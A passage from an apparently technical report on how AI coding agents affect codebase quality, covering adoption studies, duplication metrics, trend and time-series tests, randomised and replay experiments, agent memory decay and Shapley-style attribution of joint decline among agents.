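| Share of comment lines | +4.3% (n.s.) | +22.3% |
| Lines added per month | +76.6% | −6.3% (n.s.) |
| Commits per month | +36.3% | +3.1% (n.s.) |

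The two estimates for warnings are nearly the same, but the second comes from a much smaller group. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5% to +49%, so it is consistent with anything from a slight decrease in warnings to a large increase.

Projects that already had an AI editor gained little or no output from agents, yet their complexity still rose. This may not show that agents write more complex code, because complexity in these projects was already significantly above the model's prediction two months before the first agent pull request. Developers may have been using agents on their own machines by then, without leaving a label. Or the projects may have been entering a busy period that led them to try agents, in which case some of the 43% would have happened anyway. Agarwal and colleagues found other isolated signals of this kind in warnings and complexity. They do not think the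 signals show a sustained earlier trend, but they call them concerning.

Good comparison projects were also scarce. The model that calculated propensity scores distinguished adopters from other projects with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Scores this high mean that few non-adopters resemble the adopters.

The estimates describe only projects that kept using agents, because adopters had to have at least 10 agent pull requests. This excluded projects that tried an agent once or twice and gave up, so an operator deciding whether to try an agent can't assume that an average trial would have the same effect.

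### Later work on the same projects

The monthly data end in August 2025 for He and colleagues and in November 2025 for Agarwal and colleagues, so neither study covers the models and tools released since. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, August 2026) reports new estimates, but from the same projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied. It divides the projects by whether anyone had committed instructions or settings for AI tools to the repository. The table covers projects that had no AI editor before adopting agents.

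| Outcome | No committed AI configuration | Committed AI configuration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Duplicated-line density | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits per month | +37.6% | +27.5% |

This is weak evidence that a few files of instructions might halve the damage. If the two estimates are independent, the gap in complexity is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Projects with such files were also larger and more popular, and may have had stricter reviewers. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues checked for the files in November 2025, so some teams may have added them after adopting agents, perhaps in response to problems. The researchers present the finding as a hypothesis to test.

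The results of He et al. are a further reason for doubt. The researchers identified Cursor projects by their committed configuration files, so every Cursor project in the study had one, and complexity still rose by 42%.

*From Conversation to Contribution* (July 2026) models each project's trend before AI adoption, any immediate jump and the trend afterwards, adjusting for the project's age. This removes stable differences between projects. But the paper has no comparison group, so an event that affected every project could look like an effect of adoption.

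### Why the findings on duplication conflict

The comparisons with control groups mostly found no significant rise in duplication. GitClear, a company that sells tools for measuring developers' work, has reported steep increases. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), GitClear's latest study covered 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026 and found an 81% rise in duplicated blocks. It also found that developers revised or removed old code 74% less often, and that code that hides errors instead of dealing with them increased by 47%.

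These figures describe a trend across a collection of repositories, with no control group. *AI-Assisted Coding* (flamehaven, 2026) points out that the study doesn't separate AI use from changes in the mix of repositories and developers, in working habits or in other tools. If more of the later data came from young companies that copy code freely, the average would rise even if practices in each repository stayed the same.

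The trend and the controlled studies can both be right because they measure different things. GitClear measures the flow of duplicates in new changes, while duplicated-line density depends on the stock in the whole codebase. Suppose a codebase of one million lines has 50,000 duplicated lines, a density of 5%. During a year, developers change a million lines without altering the total size, and each new duplicated block adds 20 duplicated lines, counting both copies. If nobody removes any duplicates:

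| New blocks per million changed lines | Duplicated lines added | Density after a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 800 | 5.08% |
| 72 | 1,440 | 5.14% |

The flow is 80% higher in the second row, but density differs by only 0.06 percentage points. No study described here could detect such a small difference.

The tools also define duplicates differently. GitClear counts repeated blocks of five or more meaningful lines, while SonarQube, which the controlled studies used, generally requires blocks about twice as long. Repeated small helper functions could therefore raise GitClear's figure without raising SonarQube's.

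The controlled studies also did not rule out a moderate rise in duplication density. He et al. estimated a relative increase of 7% (95% confidence interval −2% to +17%), which would raise a density of 5% to 5.35%. Denisov-Blanch et al. found statistically significant rises of 14% and 15% in the two groups of projects without an earlier AI editor. Agarwal et al. had found a statistically insignificant rise of 8% for nearly the same projects combined, although a combined estimate should normally fall between those of the two groups. Some repositories were no longer available, and splitting the projects also changes the model used for prediction, so the duplication estimate appears sensitive to small choices.

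GitClear's results are hard to combine into one series. Its first report, by Harding (2024), covered 153 million changed lines up to the end of 2023. GitClear advertised its 2025 report as showing four times more code cloning, while LeadDev reported an eightfold rise during 2024 in blocks that duplicate adjacent code. According to GitClear's research summary, copied code rose from 8% of changes in 2021 to 18% in 2025. An eightfold rise during 2024 and an 81% rise between 2023 and 2026 can't belong to the same series unless duplication later fell sharply. The company probably changed its measure or its sample.

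GitClear also has a commercial interest in the subject, because companies that worry about code quality, or want to know which developers benefit from AI, are potential customers for its tools. This is a reason to want an independent analysis of the data, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

GitClear's own research provides some of the best evidence against reading the trend as an effect of AI. Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, analysed 2,172 weeks of work by developers at commercial companies, using records of AI use from Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code. Regular AI users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users, but only about 25% more than they themselves had produced a year earlier. Most of the raw gap therefore reflected who used AI. Harding, GitClear's chief executive, suggests that senior engineers and people at start-ups adopted AI first, and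 that developers use it more in weeks when they are already productive. The 25% figure doesn't subtract the change in non-users' output over the same year, so it isn't a difference-in-differences estimate.

Regular users also copied and pasted 4.1 times as many lines as non-users, almost exactly in proportion to their output. This is difficult to reconcile with AI causing the whole 81% rise. LeadDev reports that about a quarter of commits in the 2026 study were AI-assisted. If the other three quarters still produced duplicates at the 2023 rate, and commits were of similar size, the AI-assisted quarter must have produced them at about 4.2 times that rate:

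0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4.24 = 1.81.

Harding argues that the heaviest AI users in late 2025 were experienced enough to remove copies, and predicts more duplication as junior developers use it more. Unlabelled AI use could also explain part of the difference. For now, the evidence is consistent with a real increase in new duplicates, some of it due to AI, but is not enough to estimate AI's share reliably.

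### Adoption is not the conduct of one agent

All of these studies estimate the effect of a project's decision to adopt a tool. Adoption also changes people's behaviour. Reviewers may approve changes more quickly, or a team may start on features it had postponed. The estimated effect includes any complexity that results, even if a person wrote the code.

The estimates also combine many different agents. He and colleagues don't know which models or Cursor versions the projects used, or how many of their developers kept using Cursor. Agarwal and colleagues pooled ten named agents. An operator can't conclude from either study that one configured agent added 42% or 35% to the complexity of a particular codebase. The effect may have been zero in some projects and much larger in others.

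Developers in the comparison groups could also use chat assistants and code completion without leaving a trace. He and colleagues therefore describe their result as the effect of adopting Cursor compared with usual practice at the time, which may already have included a lot of AI use.

An operator with many repositories could better estimate one agent's effect by introducing it to them in a random order, with the same configuration each time. The repositories still waiting would be the comparison group, and the random order would prevent the busiest teams from always adopting first. This design needs many repositories because the uncertainty in the estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of their number. If 20 repositories varied as much as He and colleagues' 801 adopters, the agent would have to nearly double complexity before the operator could distinguish its effect from chance.

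## Testing for an agent's effect within a single system

Most operators have one system and no comparison group. They can detect a decline from past measurements alone, but linking it to one agent usually takes an experiment, such as assigning tasks at random or redoing past work.

### Detecting a trend

The Mann–Kendall test checks whether a series tends to rise or fall over time. It compares every value with every later one and computes

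S = (number of pairs that rise) − (number of pairs that fall).

Eight monthly warning counts form 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs, so S = 28 if the count rises every month. For n values with no trend and no ties, S averages zero and has a variance of

Var(S) = n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/18 = 8 × 7 × 21/18 = 65.3.

For a positive S, the test statistic is

z = (S − 1)/√Var(S) = 27/8.08 = 3.34,

well above the usual threshold of 1.96. For ten or fewer values, PNNL's *Mann-Kendall Test For Monotonic Trend*, a guide from an American national laboratory, recommends a table of exact probabilities instead of z. In this case the exact probability is easy to calculate, since eight values in random order rise throughout in only one of 8! = 40,320 possible orders.

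Sen's slope estimates how fast the series is changing. It is the median of the slopes between all pairs of values, so one odd month has little influence on it. Suppose the monthly warning counts are 500, 510, 520, 530, 540, 550, 560 and 700, and a large import of outside code inflated the last one. Sen's slope is 10 warnings a month, while an ordinary line of best fit gives 21.

*On Software Ageing Indicators in OpenStack* (2024) notes that researchers often use the two together to study software aging, the gradual decline of a running program. Santos and colleagues applied them to the four web services generated with Bolt. The rise in memory use was significant in all four, but response times rose in two and fell in the other two. Memory use grew fastest in the credit card service, yet its responses became faster overall. An operator should therefore choose the metric before running the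 test, because another metric may show the opposite trend.

The test can also report a trend in a healthy program. Machida, Andrzejak and colleagues (2013), in *On the Effectiveness of Mann-Kendall Test for Detection of Software Aging*, wrote a program that repeatedly requested and released memory, leaking 0%, 0.5% or 1% of the blocks. They took readings about every nine seconds for 5,000 seconds. When they tested the latest 40 readings of the whole machine's free memory, they found a trend almost all the time, even with no leak. Testing the program's own memory use gave fewer false alarms but missed many of the real leaks. Testing all readings since the start worked well after 2,000 seconds under light and normal loads, but false alarms persisted under heavy load. These results weaken the evidence from Santos and colleagues, who also measured memory for the whole machine.

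*A Comprehensive Study on Software Aging across Android Versions and Vendors* (2020) used a stricter rule, accepting a trend only if the Mann–Kendall test and at least two of three other tests agreed. This helps with some errors, but all the tests assume independent readings, so they can all be wrong when readings depend on one another.

### Why a steady rise can mean less than it seems

In most systems, successive readings are related. This month's warning count is last month's count plus whatever changed, so a high month usually follows a high month. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and positive autocorrelation makes a trend look more significant than it is.

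If a codebase's warnings are equally likely to rise or fall each month, independently of earlier changes, the chance that each of eight monthly counts is higher than the last is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128. This is 315 times the 1 in 40,320 chance that the Mann–Kendall test assumes. Eight rising counts would still be some evidence of decline, but far weaker evidence than z = 3.34 suggests.

Butler (2015), in *Mann-Kendall for autocorrelated data*, generated 100 values with no trend, in which each value kept 80% of the previous one's distance from the average. The ordinary Mann-Kendall test gave z = −3.98, with a p-value of 0.00007. A standard correction treated the 100 values as equivalent to about 29 independent ones and raised the p-value to 0.03, so the test still falsely detected a trend at the 5% level.

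More data does not necessarily solve this problem. Yue, Pilon and colleagues (2002), in *The influence of autocorrelation on the ability to detect trend*, simulated trendless series of 20 to 150 values. False alarms became more common as autocorrelation increased, and were about as common in long series as in short ones. The correction Butler used left too many false alarms in series of 20 and 50 values. Another remedy, pre-whitening, subtracts the part of each value that the previous one predicted. It brought the false alarm rate back to the intended 5%, but it also shrinks any real trend, so Yue and colleagues recommend estimating and removing the trend before measuring the autocorrelation.

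With only a year or two of monthly counts, an operator can't rely on a correction for autocorrelation. Testing the monthly changes is usually safer than testing the totals, because the changes tend to be less correlated with one another. If warnings rise by an average of 40 a month, with a standard error of 10, the growth is clearly above zero.

A convincing trend shows only that the metric is rising, and the cause could be organic growth, the agent or a change in the code checker. Langner and Andrzejak (2013), in *Detecting Software Aging in a Cloud Computing Framework by Comparing Development Versions*, narrowed down the cause by comparing the runtime behavior of successive versions of the same software. An operator could likewise run the versions from before and after an agent's change under the same load. If memory grows only in the later version, the change is a likely cause.

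### Testing for a change at a known date

An interrupted time series tests whether a metric's level or trend changed when something happened, such as an agent starting work. For one system, a simple model is

Yₜ = a + bt + cDₜ + d(t − T)Dₜ + error,

where Yₜ is the metric in month t, T is the month the agent started, and Dₜ is 0 before then and 1 afterwards. The earlier trend is b, the immediate jump is c, and the change in the trend is d. An agent that adds a little extra complexity with every task should show up mainly in d.

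Comparing averages before and after the agent's arrival is simpler, but it counts any existing trend as part of the agent's effect. If warnings rise by 20 a month for two years and an agent with no effect arrives halfway through, the second year's average will be 240 higher than the first. The model above would correctly give zero for both c and d.

In *From Conversation to Contribution*, a before-and-after comparison and a time-series model gave different results. The average share of commits that fixed bugs rose from 9.6% to 16.9% after projects adopted AI tools, but the model found no significant jump and an essentially flat trend afterwards. Total commits had fallen from 19.2 to 7.7 a month, so bug fixes probably made up a larger share of a smaller total. The raw increase is therefore poor evidence that code quality got worse, although the non-significant result doesn't prove that quality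 was unaffected.

The forecast is reliable only with enough history. If monthly counts vary independently by about 10 warnings around a straight line, a forecast six months ahead has a standard error of about 21 warnings with six months of data and about 6 with 24 months. Autocorrelation would increase both errors.

Some systems have no usable history because agents worked on them from the start. *From Conversation to Contribution* had to leave 632 of its 1,240 repositories out of the before-and-after analysis because their first recorded AI chat took place on or before the date they were created on GitHub.

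A bigger problem is that something else may have changed at the same time. If the agent started in May, just as the company released a major new version, the model can't separate their effects. Hiring six engineers in May would cause the same problem, and so would updating the AI model behind another agent already working on the system.

A dated list of releases, staff changes and model updates helps the operator identify these conflicts. Parts of the system that the agent can't edit can also serve as a rough comparison group. If warnings rise equally in the code it can edit and the code it can't, a shared cause is more likely. This check can fail if the agent's work adds complexity to the protected code, for instance by forcing engineers to write workarounds there.

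### Assigning tasks at random

Random assignment is the best way to stop one agent from getting all the hard tasks. The operator lists tasks that either of two agents could do, groups them by type and expected size, and randomly assigns each task in a group to one of the agents. For every task, the operator measures how much the metric changes from just before the work starts to just after the merge.

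The operator should count each task under the agent that received it, even if the agent gave up and someone else finished it. Otherwise, an agent will look better if it abandons difficult tasks.

The number of tasks needed per agent is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the results and δ is the difference to detect. The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose the operator wants to detect a difference of 2 complexity points per task, and results vary by 10 points. Then

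n = 2 × 2.8² × (10/2)² = 392,

or about 400 tasks per agent. Halving the difference to 1 point would take four times as many.

This makes small effects hard to attribute to one agent, even when they matter. An extra 2 points per task adds up to 2,000 points over 1,000 tasks. But if two agents share 20 tasks a week, the experiment will take 39 weeks, and at least one of the agents will probably have changed by then.

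Comparing agents on warnings may require even larger samples because a small share of commits introduces all of them, as Liu and colleagues found. At the rates in their study, detecting a 20% difference between two agents' averages would take at least 4,000 commits per agent.

Randomised trials of maintainability face the same difficulty. *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024) set out a two-phase trial in which developers first extended a program with or without an AI assistant, and other developers then extended a randomly assigned copy of the resulting code without AI. *Echoes of AI* (2025) reports the results. When the first developer habitually used AI, the second took an estimated 12.6% less time if the first had used an assistant in the trial, but plausible effects ranged from 45.8% less time to 32.7% more. The estimated probability that AI had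 made the later work faster was 76%, falling to 38–39% under more pessimistic starting assumptions. Whether the second developer finished in one sitting strongly affected the time taken, so even a randomised trial needs records of ordinary interruptions.

Randomising tasks within one codebase also misses some of the harm. If agent A leaves behind a confusing design, both agents will work in it later, and both may produce worse code. The comparison is still fair for what each agent adds directly, but the damage A does to later work largely cancels out. Assigning agents to separate modules would capture more of that damage, but a system with eight modules then provides only eight units to compare, however many tasks the agents complete.

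### Switching an agent on and off

An operator with only one agent may try running it for two months, pausing it for two, and repeating. This works for effects that stop when the agent does, such as the load it puts on a server. It fails for lasting damage if the operator compares the system's level of degradation in the months when the agent runs and the months when it is paused.

Suppose an agent adds 50 warnings a month to a codebase that starts with 1,000, and nobody else adds or removes any.

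| Months | Agent | Warnings at the end of each month | Monthly change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | on | 1,050, 1,100 | +50 |
| 3–4 | off | 1,100, 1,100 | 0 |
| 5–6 | on | 1,150, 1,200 | +50 |
| 7–8 | off | 1,200, 1,200 | 0 |

Comparing the monthly changes in warnings correctly gives the agent's effect as 50 added warnings per active month. Comparing average totals makes the agent seem to improve the code, because the codebase averages 1,125 warnings in the months with the agent and 1,150 in the months without it. The average without the agent is higher because its warnings remain in the code during the pauses.

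Medical trials that switch patients between drugs often leave a gap for the first drug to wear off. A codebase doesn't recover on its own during a gap, so the operator would have to restore it to its earlier state.

Comparing changes also gives the wrong answer when the agent's work affects what people do later. If engineers add 20 warnings a month during the pauses because they have to work around the agent's design, the difference falls from 50 to 30, even though neither increase would have happened without the agent. Scheduling all the clean-up work during pauses makes the agent look worse than it is.

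People may also save large tasks for the months when the agent is available. Choosing the dates at random and announcing them late makes this harder. Random dates also prevent the operator from always switching the agent on at the busiest times.

### Replaying work from a saved state

In a replay, another agent or person redoes past tasks from a saved state, which avoids months of waiting. Both attempts start from the same code, so neither has an easier task or a cleaner codebase.

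This can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. In the earlier example, each agent needed 392 tasks to reveal a 2-point difference. If both agents do the same tasks and their results have a correlation of 0.8, about 80 tasks are enough. An agent may do the same task differently each time, so the operator should repeat some replays to find out how much of the difference between agents is due to chance.

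*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* plans to use replay on a large scale. It is a Stage 1 registered report, which sets out a study's methods before the work begins, so it has no results. The researchers will draw on a dataset of 450 established open-source projects and more than 628,000 issues (bug reports and other requests). They will use only fixes from before 2021, to keep AI-written code out of the human group, and follow these steps:

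1. Find the commit in which a developer resolved an issue, and return the repository to its state just before that commit.
2. Give an agent the issue's description and the restored code, but not the developer's fix or the project's history.
3. Run the same static-analysis tools on the whole codebase after the developer's fix and, separately, after the agent's.
4. Add up the differences for each release, apply them to the project's recorded metrics, and compare how fast debt grows in the real and hypothetical histories.

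The agents will all use OpenCode, with GLM-5, Qwen3.5-397b or Kimi K2.5 as the model, so differences between them will mostly come from the model rather than the software around it. Because the projects are public, the models may have seen the original fixes in training, which could make the agents' fixes more like the developers' than they would be on new work.

The fourth step is the weakest because each agent starts from code that people maintained. An agent never has to build on its own earlier fixes, although SlopCodeBench suggests that much of the degradation accumulates when it does. Coppola and colleagues, who designed the study, acknowledge that adding the differences together assumes the changes are independent. They call the resulting histories a first-order approximation, not a causal reconstruction. Their design should give useful evidence about single fixes but could underestimate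 how quickly an agent's code degrades.

An operator can capture this accumulation by replaying a chain of tasks, each starting from the code the previous one left. This takes more compute, and the original requests become less realistic as the replayed code diverges from the original. For example, a request to repair a particular function makes no sense if the replacement agent never wrote that function. Chains of five or ten related tasks are a reasonable compromise.

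A replay also needs the old package versions, test data and instructions, because changing any of them could change the result. If the provider has withdrawn the agent's model, the operator can't rerun the original agent and has to rely on its recorded work. When several agents contributed, the operator can run replays with different combinations of them removed and use the results to calculate Shapley values, which divide the joint effect among the agents.

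### Agents that change during the test

The results of all these methods are harder to interpret if the agent changes during the test. A provider may update the model, and an agent that keeps notes between sessions can change even if the model stays the same. For example, an agent whose notes no longer record which package the project uses for web requests may add a second one.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, built AgingBench to measure this kind of change. In the main tests, an agent goes through 50 sessions and answers questions at ten checkpoints about facts from earlier sessions. Zhu and colleagues distinguish four ways in which its memory can fail:

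- **Compression:** the agent loses details when it summarises or rewrites its notes.
- **Interference:** similar entries accumulate, and the agent misses or confuses the right one.
- **Revision:** the agent uses an old value after a newer one has replaced it.
- **Maintenance:** an event such as a model replacement removes information the agent had kept.

None of the ten memory systems tested did best on all four. One system kept the full history and searched it for relevant passages. It lost no facts, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy with it still fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50. Such failures could be hard to notice because the model rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else.

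To locate these failures, Zhu and colleagues asked the same questions under three conditions. The first used the agent's normal memory. The second replaced its search with a perfect one but kept its stored notes. The third gave it the relevant parts of the original history. If the shares of correct answers are P₁, P₂ and P₃, then

search error = P₂ − P₁,
writing error = P₃ − P₂,
use error = 1 − P₃.

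Suppose an agent answers 50% correctly with its normal memory, 70% with perfect search and 95% with the original history. Search accounts for 20 percentage points of the errors, the notes for 25, and the model's use of the information for 5, so improving the notes would be the best place to start. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a guide to repair, not an exact causal breakdown, since the stages can interact.

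They also replaced the model at session 30 and compared each run with an identical run that kept the old model. The replacement barely affected memory systems that searched stored records, but some systems that rewrote their own notes lost many more facts. In one such system that started with Claude Haiku 4.5, it increased the share of stored facts lost by 64 percentage points. A newer model does not necessarily keep notes better. Without a replacement, the same system lost 88% of facts with Haiku 5.5 and 30% with Haiku 4.5.

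AgingBench measures recall, not damage to a codebase, so these figures don't show how much worse an agent's code would become. Zhu and colleagues found that agents were less accurate when a task depended on a remembered fact than when asked for the fact directly. An operator who only quizzes an agent about its project may therefore overestimate how well it will remember during real work.

An operator can use paired runs to separate changes in the agent from changes in the codebase. This requires saving the agent's memory, model version and instructions along with the code. Suppose the operator saves the agent and the code in March and again in September, then runs the same set of tasks with each of the four combinations of agent and code. The table gives the average number of warnings added per task.

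| | March codebase | September codebase |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March agent | 5 | 8 |
| September agent | 6 | 12 |

Between March and September, the observed rate rose by 7 warnings per task, from 5 to 12. The change in the codebase alone accounts for 3 of the 7, and the change in the agent alone accounts for 1. The other 3 appear only when the September agent works on the September codebase.

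## Dividing a joint decline among several agents

Agents that build on each other's work can cause harm jointly, as the newer agent and the newer codebase did in the March and September example. When this happens, their separate effects do not add up to the total decline.

Suppose agent A designs a data format that forces later code to handle every field separately, and agent B writes most of the code that uses it. Agent C works on an unrelated part of the system. The operator replays the work with every combination of the three agents. A reference agent does the tasks of any absent agent, so every version has the same features. The table shows how many points of complexity each combination adds beyond what the reference agent adds when it does all the work.

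| Agents present | Points of decline |
| --- | --- |
| A | 100 |
| B | 100 |
| C | 200 |
| A and B | 600 |
| A and C | 300 |
| B and C | 300 |
| A, B and C | 800 |

Agents A and B together cause a decline of 600 points, but each alone causes only 100. The remaining 400 come from the combination. B's long-winded style does little harm when the format is good, and A's format does little harm when a careful agent writes the code that uses it.

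### Three rules, three answers

An agent's stand-alone effect is the decline it causes when the other two are absent. Its leave-one-out effect is the total decline minus the decline that occurs without it. For agent A, this is 800 − 300 = 500. Its Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the decline over all the orders in which the agents could join.

| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
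| Stand-alone | 100 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Leave-one-out | 500 | 500 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Shapley value | 300 | 300 | 200 | 800 |

The stand-alone effects omit the 400 joint points, the leave-one-out effects count them in full for both A and B, and the Shapley values assign half to each. All three rules assign C 200 points, because C adds 200 whichever other agents are present. If no agents interacted, the three rules would give the same result for every agent.

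Leave-one-out effects are still the right figures for deciding whether to replace a single agent. An operator who replaces only A with the reference agent can expect to save 500 points, not 300. Replacing both A and B saves 600, not the 1,000 obtained by adding their leave-one-out effects. Shapley values don't predict the result of any particular replacement, so they are better suited to dividing a clean-up bill.

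### How the Shapley value works

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, and it became a central concept in game theory (Hart 2008, *Shapley Value*). Three agents can be ordered in six ways.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | 100 | 500 | 200 |
| A, C, B | 100 | 500 | 200 |
| B, A, C | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| B, C, A | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 500 | 200 |
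| C, B, A | 500 | 100 | 200 |
| Average | 300 | 300 | 200 |

For n agents, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that excludes agent i, |S| is the number of agents in the group, and v(S) is the decline that the group causes. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. For A, the formula gives 100/3 + 500/6 + 100/6 + 500/3 = 300.

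Shapley derived the value from axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* condenses into three. A common version has four:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the total.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Dummy:** an agent that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if an operator adds two costs together, each agent's share of the sum is the sum of its shares.

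No other rule satisfies all four.

The orders are used only for averaging and need not match the order in which the agents actually worked. If A, B and C worked in that sequence, attributing to each the decline it added at the time would give 100, 500 and 200. These figures also add up to 800, but B's figure includes the whole joint effect because B worked second. A before-and-after comparison of commits has the same bias.

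Dividing the joint effect equally, as the symmetry axiom requires, is also open to objection because it doesn't account for what each agent controlled or knew. B had no say in the format, which is a reason to attribute more of the effect to A. But B could see that the format was bad and kept building on it.

### Replays and shortcuts

Each combination of agents needs its own replay, except the one that actually ran. Three agents therefore need 2³ − 1 = 7 replays, ten need 1,023, and twenty need 1,048,575.

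The operator can reduce the number of replays by drawing some orders at random and averaging what each agent adds. In the example, A adds 100 points in half the orders and 500 in the other half, which is a standard deviation of 200. The standard error of A's average is therefore 40 points after 25 random orders and 20 after 100. With ten agents, 100 orders could take about 900 replays, which is hardly fewer than the full set, but with twenty agents they take about 1,900 instead of a million.

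*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives two further reasons to avoid replays. The same group of agents can have different effects when they act in a different order, so a list of which agents were present doesn't fully define the comparison. Removing one agent also changes what later agents read, which may change their responses for reasons unrelated to the removed agent's contribution.

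Their alternative uses a single run. A language model traces each scored part of the final answer back to the agents whose statements supported it, and a formula divides the credit among them. In a medical question-answering task with three agents, this took 85.7% fewer model calls than evaluating every combination of agents. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.814 with those from the full calculation, where 1 means identical rankings. Jiang and colleagues prove that the two methods match only when, among other conditions, the order of the agents' actions makes no difference. That condition often fails in codebases, because later agents build on what earlier ones left.

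*The Trace Is the State* (2026) provides some evidence that real reruns are worth the effort. Its method resets a team of agents to one point in a run, replaces a single message and reruns everything after it. Estimates from four reruns had a rank correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16, compared with 0.29 for a model that predicted the outcome instead. Because the reference also came from reruns, the comparison probably favoured them. The runs were also much shorter than months of maintenance, and *Shapley-Coop* (2025) notes that the long-term effect of an agent's contribution is often not visible at first. For example, a replay that stops in June would miss problems from A's format that appear in September.

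Another shortcut is to have software read the logs and identify the agent at fault. But these tools usually look for the earliest step whose error made the run fail, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains. No single step fits that description when two habits are tolerable separately but harmful together. The tools are also less reliable on long logs. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), every method was markedly worse at finding the faulty step than the faulty agent, and two became less accurate at identifying the agent on some longer logs.

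### When no single agent makes the difference

Suppose ten agents each try to write 15 GB of logs to an empty 100 GB disk. The disk fills up, and a service goes down. The disk could have held logs from six agents (90 GB) but not seven (105 GB). If any one agent were removed, the other nine would still fill the disk, so each agent gets zero blame under the leave-one-out rule.

The Shapley value assigns each of the ten agents a tenth of the outage, because the seventh agent to join always fills the disk and each agent is seventh in a tenth of the possible orders. In *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez apply the same rule to legal cases with more causes than were needed to produce the harm.

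Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, take a different approach. They define a cause's degree of responsibility as

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before one more vote can change the result, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every vote for the winner has a degree of 1. For the disk, three other agents would have to stop before the next one made the difference, so each agent's degree is 1/4.

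| Rule | Each of ten agents | Sum | Each of seven agents | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Shapley value | 1/10 | 1 | 1/7 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/4 | 2.5 | 1 | 7 |

A degree of responsibility therefore measures how close an agent came to being decisive, not its share of the decline. Here, 1/4 means that stopping four agents would have kept the disk from filling. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that this measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

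The answer also depends on how much detail the operator includes in the causal model. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy's had not, but he is not a cause, so his degree of responsibility is zero. Similarly, if the log shows that the last three agents' writes failed because the disk was already full, those agents have a degree of zero. The other seven keep a degree of 1/4, as long as the analysis assumes that the last three would have filled any space left free.

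Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew or should have known beforehand. A doctor who had no way of knowing about a drug's side effect may be fully responsible for a death but bear no blame. The degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations that seemed possible at the time. Suppose an agent's instructions implied a 50% chance that a nightly job would clear the disk. If the agent's degree of responsibility would be 0 with the job and 1/4 without it, its degree of blame would be 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1/4 = 1/8. The definition leaves out intentions, so Chockler and Halpern don't offer it as a measure of moral responsibility.

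### Properties that no method has together

In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) studied blame in teams whose early decisions affect later ones. The total to divide is the gap between the team's best possible performance and its actual performance. To assess a group of agents' contribution to that gap, they calculated how much the team would gain if that group behaved as well as possible and the other agents behaved as before.

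It has been proved that no method of dividing blame can combine efficiency, symmetry, a zero share for agents that make no difference, and performance monotonicity. Performance monotonicity requires that if one agent changes its behaviour while the others keep theirs fixed, and the team does at least as well as before, that agent's blame does not rise.

A small example shows the conflict. Suppose a codebase avoids 100 points of duplication only if agent B puts a function in the shared library and agent A reuses it. A writes its own copy regardless. If B puts the function in the library, A alone could have prevented the decline, so A's share is 100 and B's is zero. If B keeps the function in its own module, neither could have prevented the decline alone, and symmetry gives each a share of 50. B's choice to keep the function in its own module therefore raises its share from zero to 50, even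 though the decline is 100 either way.

A share of 50 seems fair here, since B did worse work. But if hiding the function also reduced the decline by one point, to 99, B's Shapley value would still rise from 0.5 to 49.5. Training an agent to reduce its Shapley value could therefore teach it to avoid a choice that helps the system.

The table compares four methods. All of them satisfy symmetry and give zero to agents that make no difference.

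| Method | Shares add up to the total | Shares never exceed the total | Performance monotonicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | no | no | yes |
| Shapley value | yes | yes | no |
| Banzhaf index | no | no | no |
| Average participation | weaker version | yes | weaker version |

The Banzhaf index averages what an agent adds to each possible group, weighting every group equally. Average participation, the researchers' own proposal, divides each group's possible improvement equally among the members who contribute to it, then averages over all groups. If the reference agent in the opening example represents the best possible behaviour, average participation assigns about 202 points each to A and B and 167 to C, leaving 229 of the 800 unassigned.

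In a simulation with four agents, the team succeeded only if enough of them changed their behaviour. When one change was enough, the agents' leave-one-out scores added up to more than the total loss. When success needed two changes, every score was zero, as in the disk example. Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single method is best. For an operator, the Shapley value seems the better choice for dividing a fixed cost, and leave-one-out for rewarding an agent's improvement.

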